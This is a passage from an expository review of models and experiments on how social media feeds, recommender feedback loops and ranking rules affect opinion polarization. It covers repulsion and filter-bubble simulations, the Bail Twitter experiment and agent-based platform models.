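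Repulsion, in which people move away from an opinion they are shown, reverses the prediction. Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, simulated 100 people with opinions clustered around 0.5. Two people at distance $d$ interact with probability $(1/2)^{d/E}$, where $E$ measures exposure to different views. If they are within a tolerance $T$ of each other, one moves a quarter of the way towards the other. Otherwise, that person moves away by a quarter of the distance between them.

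At a tolerance $T$ of 0.15 or less, about half the population ended at each extreme, and at 0.55 or more everyone converged. Between these values, the outcome was sensitive to the tolerance. With $T = 0.25$, a moderate majority of about 80 people formed, with an extreme group of about ten on either side. The extremists repelled nearby moderates towards the opposite end, and the extreme groups grew until the centre was empty. With $T = 0.35$, the majority was about 90 people and lasted for the entire run, because the moderates whom extremists pushed away stayed close enough to the centre to be pulled back.

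Axelrod and colleagues conclude that exposure to dissimilar views can make polarization worse, although tolerance affected the outcome more than exposure did at all but the lowest levels of exposure. They also found that even a weak pull towards one's own initial position, similar to the innate opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, could prevent polarization. This matters for repulsion models in general, because most of them don't include such a pull.

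Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, ran a reinforcement model and a repulsion model with and without personalization. Personalization increased polarization under reinforcement and reduced it under repulsion. In the repulsion model, a personalized feed rarely brings opponents together, so they rarely repel each other. The most extreme users meet people who are similar but slightly less extreme, and these contacts gradually moderate their opinions.

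### Who receives a post, and the shape of the network

Keijzer and Mäs argue that even a correct influence-response function would not be enough to predict the outcome, because the outcome also depends on local communication (who sees whose posts, and when) and on the global structure of the network.

A small example compares sending a message to one person with posting it to all one's followers. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and Dan each answer yes or no to three political questions, and people can influence each other only if they share at least one answer. Ana answers yes to all three, Dan answers no to all three, and Ben and Cal answer yes to the first two and no to the third. If Ana persuades only Ben on the third question, Cal still shares an answer with Dan, so the two can still influence each other. If she posts to both Ben and Cal and persuades both, Dan shares no answers with anyone, so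 he can no longer influence the others or be influenced by them.

Keijzer and Mäs tested this on a larger scale with an older model by Axelrod, in which people copy traits from neighbours who already resemble them. They placed 100 simulated people on a grid with eight neighbours each and ran 200 simulations for each setting. Posting to everyone left more disagreement between neighbours than one-to-one messages did. The difference grew with stronger personalization until the population was so fragmented that it could hardly divide further. Since feeds distribute posts to many people, models based on conversations between pairs may underestimate the effect of personalization.

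For the global level, they arranged 120 people in a circle and connected each to the ten nearest, so a person's contacts usually knew each other. They then redirected some ties at random, which reduced this clustering without changing the number of ties. Under a bounded-confidence rule, each person was influenced only by contacts whose opinions differed from their own by less than a set threshold. A lower threshold stood for a more personalized feed.

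More separate opinion groups formed in the clustered networks at every level of personalization, and the difference was largest when personalization was strongest. A tie that closes a triangle within a group reaches nobody new, so the group has fewer chances to absorb people outside it. Suggestions that connect users with similar opinions to the same third person can therefore increase fragmentation by making the network more clustered.

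Keijzer and Mäs also argue that a small effect on exposure is no reason to dismiss personalization. A study of Facebook users found that the ranking algorithm added less to like-minded exposure than users' own choices did. But near a threshold, a small addition is enough to change the outcome. For example, raising the share of contacts in their own group from five in six to six in seven moved the two groups with mild bias from full agreement to lasting division. Whether any real platform is near such a threshold is unknown.

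### An experiment that measured the response

Keijzer, Mäs and Flache set out to measure how people respond to content and use the results in a simulation. They first simulated 50 people whose feeds showed them posts from their "bubble", the people with the most similar opinions. When a bubble contained about 80% of the population, lowering the threshold of disagreement at which people were repelled quickly moved the population from consensus to two camps at the extremes. When bubbles were small, lowering the threshold made little difference until even minor disagreements repelled people. Removing personalization could therefore help or harm, depending on the threshold, which nobody had measured in this setting.

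Keijzer and colleagues recruited participants in the Netherlands through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in politics, because strong opinions were more likely to produce disagreements large enough that repulsion should appear. The two studies had 471 participants in total, according to *Should we burst our filter bubbles?*, an IAST interview with Keijzer about the work.

In Study 1, 199 people reported their opinions on government spending on development aid and on tax deals with multinationals, using a slider. After a short unrelated task, they saw a screenshot of a Facebook post arguing for or against each policy and reported their opinions again. The researchers worded each argument to appeal either to concerns about harm and fairness, which tend to matter most to the left, or to loyalty, authority and purity, which matter more to the right. They excluded people who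 rushed, failed attention checks or said they had not enjoyed the survey. Excluding people who had not enjoyed it may have removed some of those most annoyed by opposing arguments.

The best estimates were 0.209 for $\alpha$ and 0.259 for $\alpha\gamma$, which determines how much the pull weakens with distance. With these values, a reader 20 points from an argument on a 100-point scale would move about 3 points towards it, and a reader 40 points away would move about 4. The pull disappears at about 80 points, and a reader at the maximum distance of 100 would move 5 points away.

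These movements are small next to the average change of 13 points in either direction between the two measurements. The estimate of the weakening effect is less than two standard deviations from zero. A simpler rule, in which every reader moves 4% of the way whatever the distance, predicted responses just as well. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache conclude that there is good support for assimilation that weakens with distance and only weak evidence for repulsion.

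Wording mattered more than the distance alone. Their fuller model gives the following responses for readers at the ends of the political spectrum:

| Reader | Values in the argument | Starting pull | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | Harm and fairness | 0.53 | Towards it at any distance |
| Far left | Loyalty, authority, purity | 0.10 | Towards it up to 36 points, then away |
| Far right | Loyalty, authority, purity | 0.29 | Towards it at any distance |
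| Far right | Harm and fairness | −0.12 | Away from it at any distance |

Two posts that support the same policy equally strongly could move one reader in opposite directions, depending on their wording. A function of the distance between reader and post cannot represent this on its own, and neither can a model that describes a feed by its mix of topics. But the wording effect was gone when 62 participants answered the questions again a week later. The pull of the arguments had, if anything, grown, and it reversed at a distance of about 73 points.

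The arguments in Study 2 were short statements that participants in Study 1 had written. The study included 272 participants, about a third of whom saw no argument on one of the topics. Opinion changes among people who saw an argument were indistinguishable from those among people who didn't, and the estimates were too uncertain to support even assimilation.

### Putting the estimates back into the simulation

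Keijzer, Mäs and Flache then replaced the assumed response in their simulation with the estimates from Study 1, drawing new values for each interaction to reflect their uncertainty. In 10,000 runs of this model, larger bubbles, meaning less personalization, led to less polarization on all three measures, because attraction outweighed the few encounters that pushed people apart.

The starting opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which helps to explain why there were so few. Only about 4% of random pairs in such a population are more than 0.8 apart. If the population had started in two camps at 0.05 and 0.95, the average estimates imply that each reader would have moved about 0.02 further from the other camp after every post from it. Camps at 0.15 and 0.85 would still attract each other. So the same measured response supports opening up the feeds in one population and keeping them closed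 in another. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache acknowledge that a more polarized start could change the outcome, as could a network in which people with extreme views post more often.

The choice of study also matters. The uncertain Study 2 estimates would place the reversal at about 49 points, and about a quarter of random pairs are further apart than that. Keijzer, Mäs and Flache did not simulate this case. Their result is best read as a demonstration of the method and modest evidence against the claim that opposing posts generally polarize people.

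### Evidence of backlash

The best-known evidence for that claim comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and organisations on the other side. Participants didn't know in advance what it would retweet.

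Republicans invited to follow the liberal account became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale. The estimated effect was 0.60 points for the 53 who correctly answered every weekly question about the account's content. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change could have been due to chance.

The Dutch estimates could be compatible with these results. Bail and colleagues note that the accounts they retweeted belonged to elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters, so readers may have been far enough from them in opinion to be repelled. The wording may also have mattered, since right-wing readers in the Dutch estimates moved away from arguments about harm and fairness however near or far their own opinions were. Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism, however, or rule out that Republicans reacted to seeing more politics of any kind.

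*Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, however, reports few "boomerang effects" even from strongly partisan sources. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from the other side reduced affective polarization. Keijzer and Mäs add that participants' political opinions did not change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a later Facebook experiment in which reducing posts from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on attitudes.

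Some apparent repulsion may come from the analysis. Thompson and colleagues explain that averaging over all of a person's contacts can make attraction look like repulsion. Suppose Ana's opinion is at 0.5, and she has three contacts at 0.3 and one at 0.7. She reads only the post from the contact at 0.7 and moves to 0.55. Because her contacts average 0.4, she appears to have moved away from them. A general drift of opinion in one direction can create the same illusion. Evidence for bounded confidence has a similar weakness, because people often keep their opinion after reading something, however close it is to or far from their own view. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) treats repulsion as contested, since some long-term network data support it but controlled laboratory experiments mostly do not.

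### When contact is hostile

All these functions treat an encounter as exposure to an opinion, but an encounter on social media may be an insult. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, studied more than 400,000 tweets about Zwarte Piet, a character in the Dutch Sinterklaas festival whom white people play in blackface. They trained software to classify whether users were supporting or attacking the other users they mentioned.

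Supporters and opponents of the Dutch character Black Pete interacted often on Twitter, but much of that contact was hostile. Only 3.5% of ties in the retweet network joined the two camps, which looks like two isolated echo chambers. In the mention network, 64.5% did, which looks like open debate. When Keuchenius and colleagues separated positive from negative ties, they found that 81.6% of the ties between the camps were negative and 96.6% of those within them were positive.

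The exact percentages are uncertain. Human coders agreed only moderately on whether a mention was friendly or hostile, and the software used both users' estimated stances as inputs, so it may have learned to expect hostility between opponents. A hand-coded study of Canadian politics that Keuchenius and colleagues cite found that about half of the tweets across party lines were hostile. The Dutch data do not include measurements of opinion before and after an exchange, so they cannot show whether the attacks repelled anyone.

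Hostile mentions are a problem for models built on observed interactions. Tie weights in the Friedkin-Johnsen model are never negative, so a researcher who used mentions as ties would count every insult as a pull towards the person who wrote it.

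## Feedback between clicks, recommendations and opinions

A person's response to a post also affects which posts come next, because rankers learn from clicks, likes and viewing time. Suppose Ana clicks on an article in favour of a new tax. The recommender then shows her more articles like it, which move her opinion further towards the tax and make her more likely to click on the next one. Researchers call this cycle a closed loop. Zhou and colleagues' model of timelines leaves the loop open, since each user's mix of topics stays the same however much their opinion changes.

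### One reader and a news aggregator

The simplest closed loop has one reader. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a person who gets news on one issue from an aggregator. The reader's opinion $o$ lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes a position $p$ of either −1 or 1. After each article the reader updates:

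$$o \leftarrow \alpha s + \beta o + \gamma p$$

Here $s$ is the reader's innate opinion, and the three weights add up to 1. The reader clicks on the article with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 o p$, so a reader with opinion 0.5 clicks on 75% of the articles on their own side and 25% of those on the other side.

The recommender has access only to the clicks. It starts with one article of each kind, then tracks the share of clicks each position has received. With probability $1-\epsilon$ it recommends an article from the position with the higher share, and with probability $\epsilon$ one from the other position. The second option, called exploration, lets it detect changes in the reader's taste.

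In almost every simulation one position came to dominate, and the reader's opinion settled around

$$\frac{\alpha s \pm \gamma(1-2\epsilon)}{\alpha+\gamma}$$

with a plus sign if articles in favour dominated. This is a weighted average of the innate opinion and the average article. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.7$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a reader with innate opinion 0.33 ends at about 0.52 if the articles in favour win and at −0.08 if the articles against win. Articles chosen at random would have left the same reader at 0.22. The reader clicks on 73% of the articles in the first case, 54% in the second and 50% with random articles.

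With these weights, readers whose innate opinion is between −0.45 and 0.45 can end up with either kind of feed, depending partly on early luck. Only readers outside that range reliably get articles that match their views. A completely neutral reader is equally likely to settle at 0.3 or −0.3, so a population of neutral readers would split into two camps. This cannot happen in the basic Friedkin-Johnsen model with two-way ties, because expressed polarization there never exceeds innate polarization. It can happen here because the articles bring in opinions from outside the population, all of them extreme.

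Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline influences the reader whether or not the reader clicks. In their model, articles from both sides influence the reader equally, so the reader's preference for agreeable news affects only the clicks. Any one-sidedness in the final opinion must come from the recommender's choices. They consider the assumption about headlines cautious, since a reader influenced only by the articles they clicked on would drift further.

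The drift towards the extremes also depends on the lack of moderate articles. When the dominant articles are on the reader's side, the average article has a position of 0.9 or −0.9, and the reader becomes more extreme only if their innate opinion is milder than that. A reader who starts at 1 ends at 0.97. The model therefore describes a partisan press better than a platform with a wide range of views.

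More exploration makes the effect smaller but reduces clicks. For a neutral reader, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.25 reduces the drift from 0.30 to 0.17 and the click rate from 63.5% to 54.2%. The platform would lose about 69% of the clicks it gained from personalization, while the drift would fall by only 44%, because the drift is proportional to $1-2\epsilon$ and a neutral reader's extra clicks are proportional to $(1-2\epsilon)^2$.

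### Individual change that a survey would miss

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, put a whole population through a similar loop. All users have the same weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but different innate opinions $x_0$, and a recommendation $u$ can take any position, including a moderate one:

$$x \leftarrow \alpha x_0 + \beta x + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u$$

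The recommender receives a reward, such as viewing time, that is larger when the recommendation is closer to the user's opinion. It observes the reward but not the opinion. It draws a new recommendation at random from a fixed distribution at the start and then every $T$ steps. In between, it repeats the recommendation that has brought the largest reward so far. A new draw therefore replaces the old recommendation only if it is closer to the user's current opinion.

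The number of possible histories doubles with each new draw, so Lanzetti and colleagues solve the model exactly only in two limiting cases. In the first, the recommender never explores again after the first draw, and each user gets the same random recommendation forever. Setting the new opinion equal to the old one in the update rule shows where the user ends up:

$$x = \eta\, x_0 + (1-\eta)\,u, \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

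The number $\eta$ is the weight that the innate opinion keeps in the long run.

Suppose innate opinions and recommendations both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, and $\eta = 0.5$. Everyone ends halfway between their innate opinion and a random recommendation. Because the two are independent, the variance of the final opinions is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and their standard deviation is about 0.71.

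Lanzetti and colleagues measure how far the population's opinions have moved with the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared movement that could turn the first distribution into the second. The calculation pairs the lowest opinion before with the lowest opinion after, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on, regardless of who holds them. If Ana and Ben swap opinions and no one else's change, the distance is zero. For two bell curves with the same mean, it is the squared difference between their standard deviations, here $(1-0.71)^2 \approx 0.086$.

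Individual opinions move much more than their distribution does. Each person moves half of the gap between their innate opinion and their recommendation. The average squared gap is 2, so the average squared movement is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, almost six times the change in the distribution. Other values of $\eta$ give the following results.

| Long-run weight of the innate opinion ($\eta$) | Squared distance between the distributions | Average squared movement of individuals |
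|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 1.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

The opinion distributions at $\eta = 0.75$ and $\eta = 0.25$ are identical, but individuals have moved nine times as much at $\eta = 0.25$. At $\eta = 0$ the recommender has replaced everyone's opinion with a random one, yet the distribution is the same as at the start.

A poll that interviews a new sample each time measures only the distribution, so it could miss all of this movement. A panel survey, which interviews the same people each time, would detect it. The polarization index $P$ also measures only the distribution. It is unchanged at $\eta = 0$, and at $\eta = 0.5$ it falls by half, which would look like an improvement.

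The movements cancel out this neatly only if the recommendations have the same distribution as the innate opinions. In one simulation by Lanzetti and colleagues, innate opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the recommendations were centred on 0. The whole population shifted towards the recommendations, which a survey would have detected.

The no-exploration case has almost no feedback, because the recommender repeats its first draw whatever reward it gets. In the other limiting case, it draws a new recommendation at every step, and the draws partly average out. Simulations between these limits, with a new draw every 1 to 21 steps, did use the rewards. When users gave little weight to their innate opinions, the settings that changed individual opinions most changed the overall distribution of opinions least. This discrepancy faded as users gave their innate opinions more weight.

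Users in this model have no ties to each other, and nothing one user does affects what another sees. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that users of a real platform influence each other mainly through the recommender, for example when it bases one person's recommendations on the behaviour of similar people.

### Users coupled through the algorithm

Recommending what similar people have clicked on is called collaborative filtering. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, model a group of users who repeatedly click on items, which could be songs or opinions. Let $r_{vi}$ be the number of times user $v$ has clicked on item $i$, and let $s_{uv}$ be the similarity between the click histories of $u$ and $v$, which is 1 for identical proportions and 0 for no items in common. The probability that the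 next click of user $u$ goes to item $i$ is

$$\sum_v \frac{s_{uv}^{\,a}}{\sum_w s_{uw}^{\,a}} \cdot \frac{r_{vi}^{\,b}}{\sum_j r_{vj}^{\,b}}$$

The first fraction determines how much $u$ copies each user, including $u$'s own past self. The exponent $a$ is the similarity bias, and a higher value concentrates the copying on the most similar users. The second fraction determines which of the copied user's items $u$ copies. Its exponent $b$ is the popularity bias, and a higher value favours the items with the most clicks. Standard collaborative filtering sets both exponents to 1.

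Everyone starts with the same tiny rating for every item, so nobody has any preferences. The long-run outcome in a large system depends on the two exponents:

- If $b$ is below 1, users click on all items equally often (disorder).
- If $b$ is above 1 and $a$ is below 1, everyone ends up clicking on the same item (consensus).
- If both are above 1, each user ends up clicking on a single item, but different groups choose different items (polarization).

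### Why a small change can tip the outcome

The feedback shrinks differences when $b < 1$ and enlarges them when $b > 1$. Suppose Ana copies only her own past clicks, 60% of which have gone to the first of two items. With $b = 1$, her next click goes to that item with probability 60%, so on average its share stays the same. With $b = 0.9$ the probability is 59%, and with $b = 1.1$ it is 61%. The difference is only two percentage points on this click, but over many clicks $b = 0.9$ slowly brings her back to an even split, while $b = 1.1$ pushes her towards always clicking on the same item.

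The final state changes abruptly at the threshold, but the speed of the process changes gradually. The equations in Bellina and colleagues imply that a small gap between two items grows in proportion to the number of clicks raised to the power $b-1$. With $b = 2$, the gap doubles when the number of clicks doubles, but with $b = 1.1$, the number of clicks must grow about a thousandfold for the gap to double. A platform slightly above the threshold might therefore not show the effect within any user's lifetime. Bellina and colleagues list the time needed to reach the final state as a question for future work.

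The similarity bias $a$ determines whether a minority survives. Suppose 10 of 100 users have given 99% of their clicks to one item and the other 90 have given 99% to another. The similarity between members of the two groups is about 0.02. If people copy each other's favourite item and $a = 0.5$, a minority user gives each majority member $\sqrt{0.02} = 0.14$ times the weight of a fellow minority member. The 90 majority members together still outweigh the ten, so a minority user's next click goes to the minority item only 44% of the time, and the group dissolves. If $a = 2$, each majority member has a relative weight of only 0.0004, so the next click goes to the minority item 99.6% of the time, and the group's preference for it strengthens.

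When $a$ is above 1, the first random clicks determine whether the population reaches consensus or polarizes. Consensus requires everyone to make the same choice. If ten users pick between two items independently, the probability that they all pick the same one is 1 in 512, and it shrinks towards zero with more users. In a large population, raising $a$ above 1 therefore changes the outcome from almost certain consensus to almost certain polarization.

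Bellina and colleagues consider the boundary $b = 1$ the best place for a recommender, because users there keep a varied but personal mix of items. They tested the model on listening records from the music site last.fm, using 1,000 to 5,000 users and their plays of the 500 or 1,000 most popular artists. They set $b$ to 1 because listening was spread widely across artists, and found that values of $a$ between 1.74 and 1.98 fitted best. The model matched the data only partly and did not fully reproduce the wide variation in artists' popularity. The fit also cannot show that the algorithm caused these patterns, since people have their own tastes and last.fm has a social network that the model leaves out.

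Other models with personalized selection have similar tipping points. In the standard voter model, any finite population eventually agrees. *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (2022) adds recommendations based on each person's own history and finds that the population either agrees or stays divided, depending on how strong the personalization is. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations in which the outcome also depended on the type of algorithm. Collaborative filtering based on similar users led to consensus, while matrix factorisation, which represents each user and item as a short list of numbers, led to polarization.

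In a 2019 model by Alina Sîrbu and colleagues, the platform influences who meets whom, and people respond only to opinions near their own (bounded confidence). The chance that Ana meets someone whose opinion is at distance $d$ from hers is proportional to $d^{-g}$, where $g$ is the strength of the algorithm's bias. If Ben's opinion is 0.1 away from hers and Cal's is 0.4 away, she is equally likely to meet either when $g = 0$, four times as likely to meet Ben as Cal when $g = 1$, and 16 times as likely when $g = 2$. Opinions fragment into more groups as the bias grows, because people who could still have influenced each other rarely meet.

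Also in 2019, Nicola Perra and Luis Rocha gave each user a timeline of several opinions, including those of friends, and compared ways of sorting it. According to Davidson and Ye's summary in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), all but one of the sorting methods left an evenly divided population evenly divided. However, when the recommender inserted one particular stance into the timelines, opinions quickly moved towards it.

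These thresholds come from models, and no platform has reported finding one. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, a preregistered experiment with collaborative filtering, reports that small changes to the metrics for sampling and ranking posts affected participants' beliefs. This could happen without a threshold, since beliefs could change gradually with the metrics.

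### When one item goes viral

Davidson and Ye combine the individual loop with a signal from the whole population. Their 500 users each see one item at a time, as on TikTok, from a set with stances evenly spaced between −1 and 1. Users like an item, dislike it or do neither, depending on how far it is from their own opinion. They watch more of an item if it is on their side of the issue, and the more they watch, the more it moves their opinion. An anchor with weight 0.1 pulls each user's opinion back toward its initial value.

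The recommender gives each item a score for each user:

$$(1-\omega)\,\frac{A+B}{2} + \omega\, C$$

$A$ is the share of times the user liked the item when it appeared, $B$ reflects how much of it the user usually watched, and $C$ is the item's share of all likes in the population over recent steps. The weight $\omega$ sets how much popularity counts compared with personal history. The recommender then picks an item at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen.

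With eleven stances, polarization and radicalization rose when $\omega$ was below about 0.5 and fell when it was higher. These changes were much larger in a population that started out mostly neutral than in one that was already divided. Above the threshold, a neutral or nearly neutral item tended to go viral. An item that gets more likes appears in more feeds and collects still more likes, and opinions gather around its stance. The longer the recommender's memory for likes, the more weight popularity needed before an item went viral.

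Neutral items have an advantage in a mostly neutral population because most users are close enough to like them. Under the formulas in Davidson and Ye, a user at 0.5 likes a neutral item with a probability of about 97%, compared with about 2% for a user at 1. Virality moderated these users because the audience was mostly neutral. An extreme item would have pulled them the other way if it had gone viral.

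The number of available stances also mattered. With two, at −1 and 1, both populations became highly polarized, as did the reader in Rossi and colleagues' model. With three to nine, polarization fell, especially when the number was odd and one item was neutral. With eleven or more, most users found something close to their own opinion, and the distribution of opinions hardly changed. These last results are for recommendations that give equal weight to popularity and personal history.

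Davidson and Ye consider the result for many stances consistent with that of Lanzetti and colleagues, who also found that distributions stayed the same. But the reasons could differ. If users see only items that match their opinions, each user's opinion barely changes, whereas in Lanzetti and colleagues' model, individual opinions can change a lot while the changes cancel out. Davidson and Ye's two opinion measures depend only on the final distribution, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

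All users in this model contribute to the same count of likes, and only one item went viral except in the case with two stances. Davidson and Ye suggest that a recommender that looked for groups of similar users might let different items go viral in different groups. Popularity could then deepen a division instead of reducing it.

### Ranking by popularity

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion about popularity. In their model, readers arrive one at a time, each with an existing belief, to look for information about an uncertain matter, such as the benefit of a vaccine. Beliefs and news items both follow bell curves centred on the truth. Readers can see which side an item is on before clicking, and most prefer their own side. Readers are also more likely to click on higher-ranked items.

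After clicking, a reader may highlight the item, which represents liking or sharing it. Readers highlight only items close to their own belief, and those with extreme beliefs do so more often. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that a reader is willing to highlight at all is 0 at the centre of the distribution, 39% at one standard deviation from it and 86% at two. Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and each highlight adds a further $\eta$ (unrelated to the $\eta$ above). The platform ranks items by popularity.

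If readers choose their own side three times out of four, an item at the centre gets a highlight from about 1.5% of those who click on it, and an item one standard deviation away gets one from about 13%. When highlights add nothing to the ranking ($\eta = 0$), a click is worth the same to both items. When each highlight adds 10 points ($\eta = 10$), a click brings the first item 1.15 points on average and the second 2.3. The second item therefore climbs the ranking about twice as fast per click, and its higher rank brings more clicks from everybody. Germano and colleagues show that raising $\eta$ increases engagement, misinformation (the distance of the clicked items from the truth) and polarization. They propose a tax on each highlight to discourage platforms from setting $\eta$ high.

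They also consider personalized rankings, in which clicks and highlights from the other side count for less in a reader's ranking. Personalization further raises engagement and polarization but does not affect misinformation, because it changes which side's items people see, not how far those items are from the truth. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title using a similar model, with parameters taken from experiments with people.

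Germano and colleagues' results differ from Davidson and Ye's mainly because they make different assumptions about who likes items. In Davidson and Ye's simulations, people in the middle are numerous and like neutral items readily, so popularity favours the middle. Germano and colleagues assume that these people rarely highlight anything, which leaves popularity to favour the views of a vocal minority. They cite several studies of online behaviour to support this assumption.

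Germano and colleagues also studied a real change in a ranking formula. In early 2018, Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update gave more weight to shares and reactions and less to clicks. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared people who got political information from the internet, and Facebook in particular, with people who did not, before and after the update. The first group became more likely to report extreme ideological positions, and their affective polarization increased relative to the second group.

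This comparison is one of the few tests of a change that reached all of a platform's users at once. But people chose whether to use Facebook, and anything else that affected the two groups differently after early 2018 would also appear in the results. The update also gave less weight to reactions from people who were not the user's friends, which Germano and colleagues treat as an increase in personalization. The surveys therefore cannot separate the effect of rewarding shares from that of personalization.

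### What each model counts as polarization

| Model | What moves | What counts as polarization or change |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues | One reader's opinion | The reader ends up more extreme than their innate opinion |
| Lanzetti and colleagues | Every user's opinion | No polarization measure; distance between distributions and average individual movement |
| Bellina and colleagues | Click histories | Groups of users each click on a different single item |
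| Davidson and Ye | Every user's opinion | Average distance from the mean opinion; average squared opinion measures radicalization |
| Germano and colleagues | Rankings, with beliefs fixed | Gap between the average items that the two sides click on |

These definitions can give different results for the same event. If a recommender moved a thousand neutral people to 0.8, each would become more extreme by Rossi and colleagues' definition. Davidson and Ye's radicalization measure would rise from 0 to 0.64, while their polarization measure, like $P$, would stay at zero. By Bellina and colleagues' definition, a population is polarized if half listens only to jazz and half only to Bach, even if neither group objects to the other's music. In Germano and colleagues' model, polarization can rise without anyone changing their mind.

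For this reason, it is hard to combine the findings into one estimate of how much feedback loops polarize people. *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks* reports a small but significant increase in polarization from personalized recommendations, even among simulated users who update their beliefs rationally, whereas the readers in Rossi and colleagues' model can change sides. The recommender's goal also matters. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, a recommender that only maximized engagement increased opinion clustering, while one that also took clustering into account reduced it but somewhat lowered user satisfaction.

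In all five models in the table, people engage most with items close to their own views or on their own side, so the recommender tends to show them more opinions like their own unless popularity changes the ranking. A recommender that learned from angry replies would instead show Ana more of the posts she objects to. If those posts moved her opinion further from theirs, each reply would lead to more posts that did the same.

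## Simulating a platform post by post

Most models of feeds and opinions replace the feed with an average, such as a tie weight or a topic's share of a timeline. Researchers can keep the individual posts by simulating the platform with an agent-based model. The program stores a population of users, the ties between them and every post. It fills each feed using an explicit ranking rule, calculates how each user reacts, and repeats the cycle many times. The researchers then measure opinions and ties across the population. An agent-based model can combine biased readers, unfollowing and a recommender that learns. But it is usually too complicated to solve with algebra, so researchers have to run it repeatedly to find out how it behaves, and they may struggle to tell which of its rules produced a result.

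### One day on a simulated Twitter

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, modeled Twitter in daily cycles. Suppose Ana is a user. The recommender collects the previous day's messages from the accounts she follows, predicts how likely she is to share each one, and puts the most likely ones at the top of her feed. Ana scrolls down and stops to read some of them. A factor representing her negativity bias makes her more likely to stop at a negative message.

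A simulated user who reads a message is less likely to share it the further its author's opinion is from hers. In one version of the model, her chance of sharing it is about 37% at a distance of 0.2 and 5% at a distance of 0.6. If she shares the message, her opinion shifts by some fraction of that distance, and her followers can see the message the next day.

Each message Ana reads also adds its distance from her opinion to a disagreement score for the account it came from. The score decays by 10% a day. When it passes 0.5, Ana unfollows the account and follows a random contact of one of her contacts instead. The recommender learns from what users have shared, so the model is a closed loop.

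### Negativity and opinion in the French model

Chavalarias and colleagues took most of the model's settings from French political tweets posted in autumn 2021, a few months before a presidential election. They mapped users by their retweets, placing people who retweet each other close together. The map formed a ring, so they represented each user's opinion as a position on a circle instead of a line. Since Twitter did not reveal what it showed people, they used retweets and quotes to approximate who reads whom. They also used software to classify 190,000 tweets by tone and estimate how much negative content people post and share.

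They compared a chronological feed with three rankers trained to predict sharing. The first ranker used only tone, the second used only popularity (including how often the user had shared the author before), and the third used both.

The tone-based ranker showed users 26% more negative content on average than the chronological feed did, although nobody had programmed it to favour negativity. Users stopped more often at negative messages and so shared more of them, and the ranker learned this. Any negativity bias among users produced overexposure, and its size hardly depended on the strength of the bias. This is probably because the ranker sorts messages, so a slightly higher prediction is enough to move one above its competitors.

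Chavalarias and colleagues also emphasise that some users' overexposure exceeded 300%, but such extremes also occurred with the chronological feed. The overexposure ratio was above 3.5 for 3.1% of users with that feed and for 2.6% to 3.6% with the rankers, so the average is a better guide to the effect of ranking.

Among users with fewer than ten friends (accounts they read), overexposure rose with the number of friends. A larger pool of messages gives the ranker more engaging ones to choose from. But the correlation was only 0.02, so the number of friends explained almost none of the variation in overexposure.

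The two rankers that used popularity made communities in the retweet network more uniform in opinion and moved them further apart, while the tone-based ranker had the same effect on opinions as the chronological feed. The ranker's most informative input was how often a user had already shared an author's posts, so it kept showing users the same authors.

The real network had already formed under Twitter's own recommender, so Chavalarias and colleagues also started 25,000 simulated users on an artificial network and ran the model for two months. The rankers now separated the communities more than the chronological feed did. Users who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the 1% most influential users as in the whole population. The chronological feed also favoured negative users, because the model's readers themselves prefer negative messages.

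The model's rule for opinion change appears to fit well, with more than 75% of the opinions within 0.05 of the measured ones after 30 simulated days. But the researchers measure opinion from retweets, so someone who retweets an account more often moves towards it on the map whether or not their beliefs change. The fit therefore can't show that reading the feed persuades anyone.

The unfollowing rule is an assumption. With the values above, a user who reads one message a day from an account eventually unfollows it if their opinions differ by more than about 0.06, on a circle where the maximum distance is 1. Real users are probably more tolerant. Chavalarias and colleagues report that other values gave the same qualitative results.

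### Who receives a post and who gets seen

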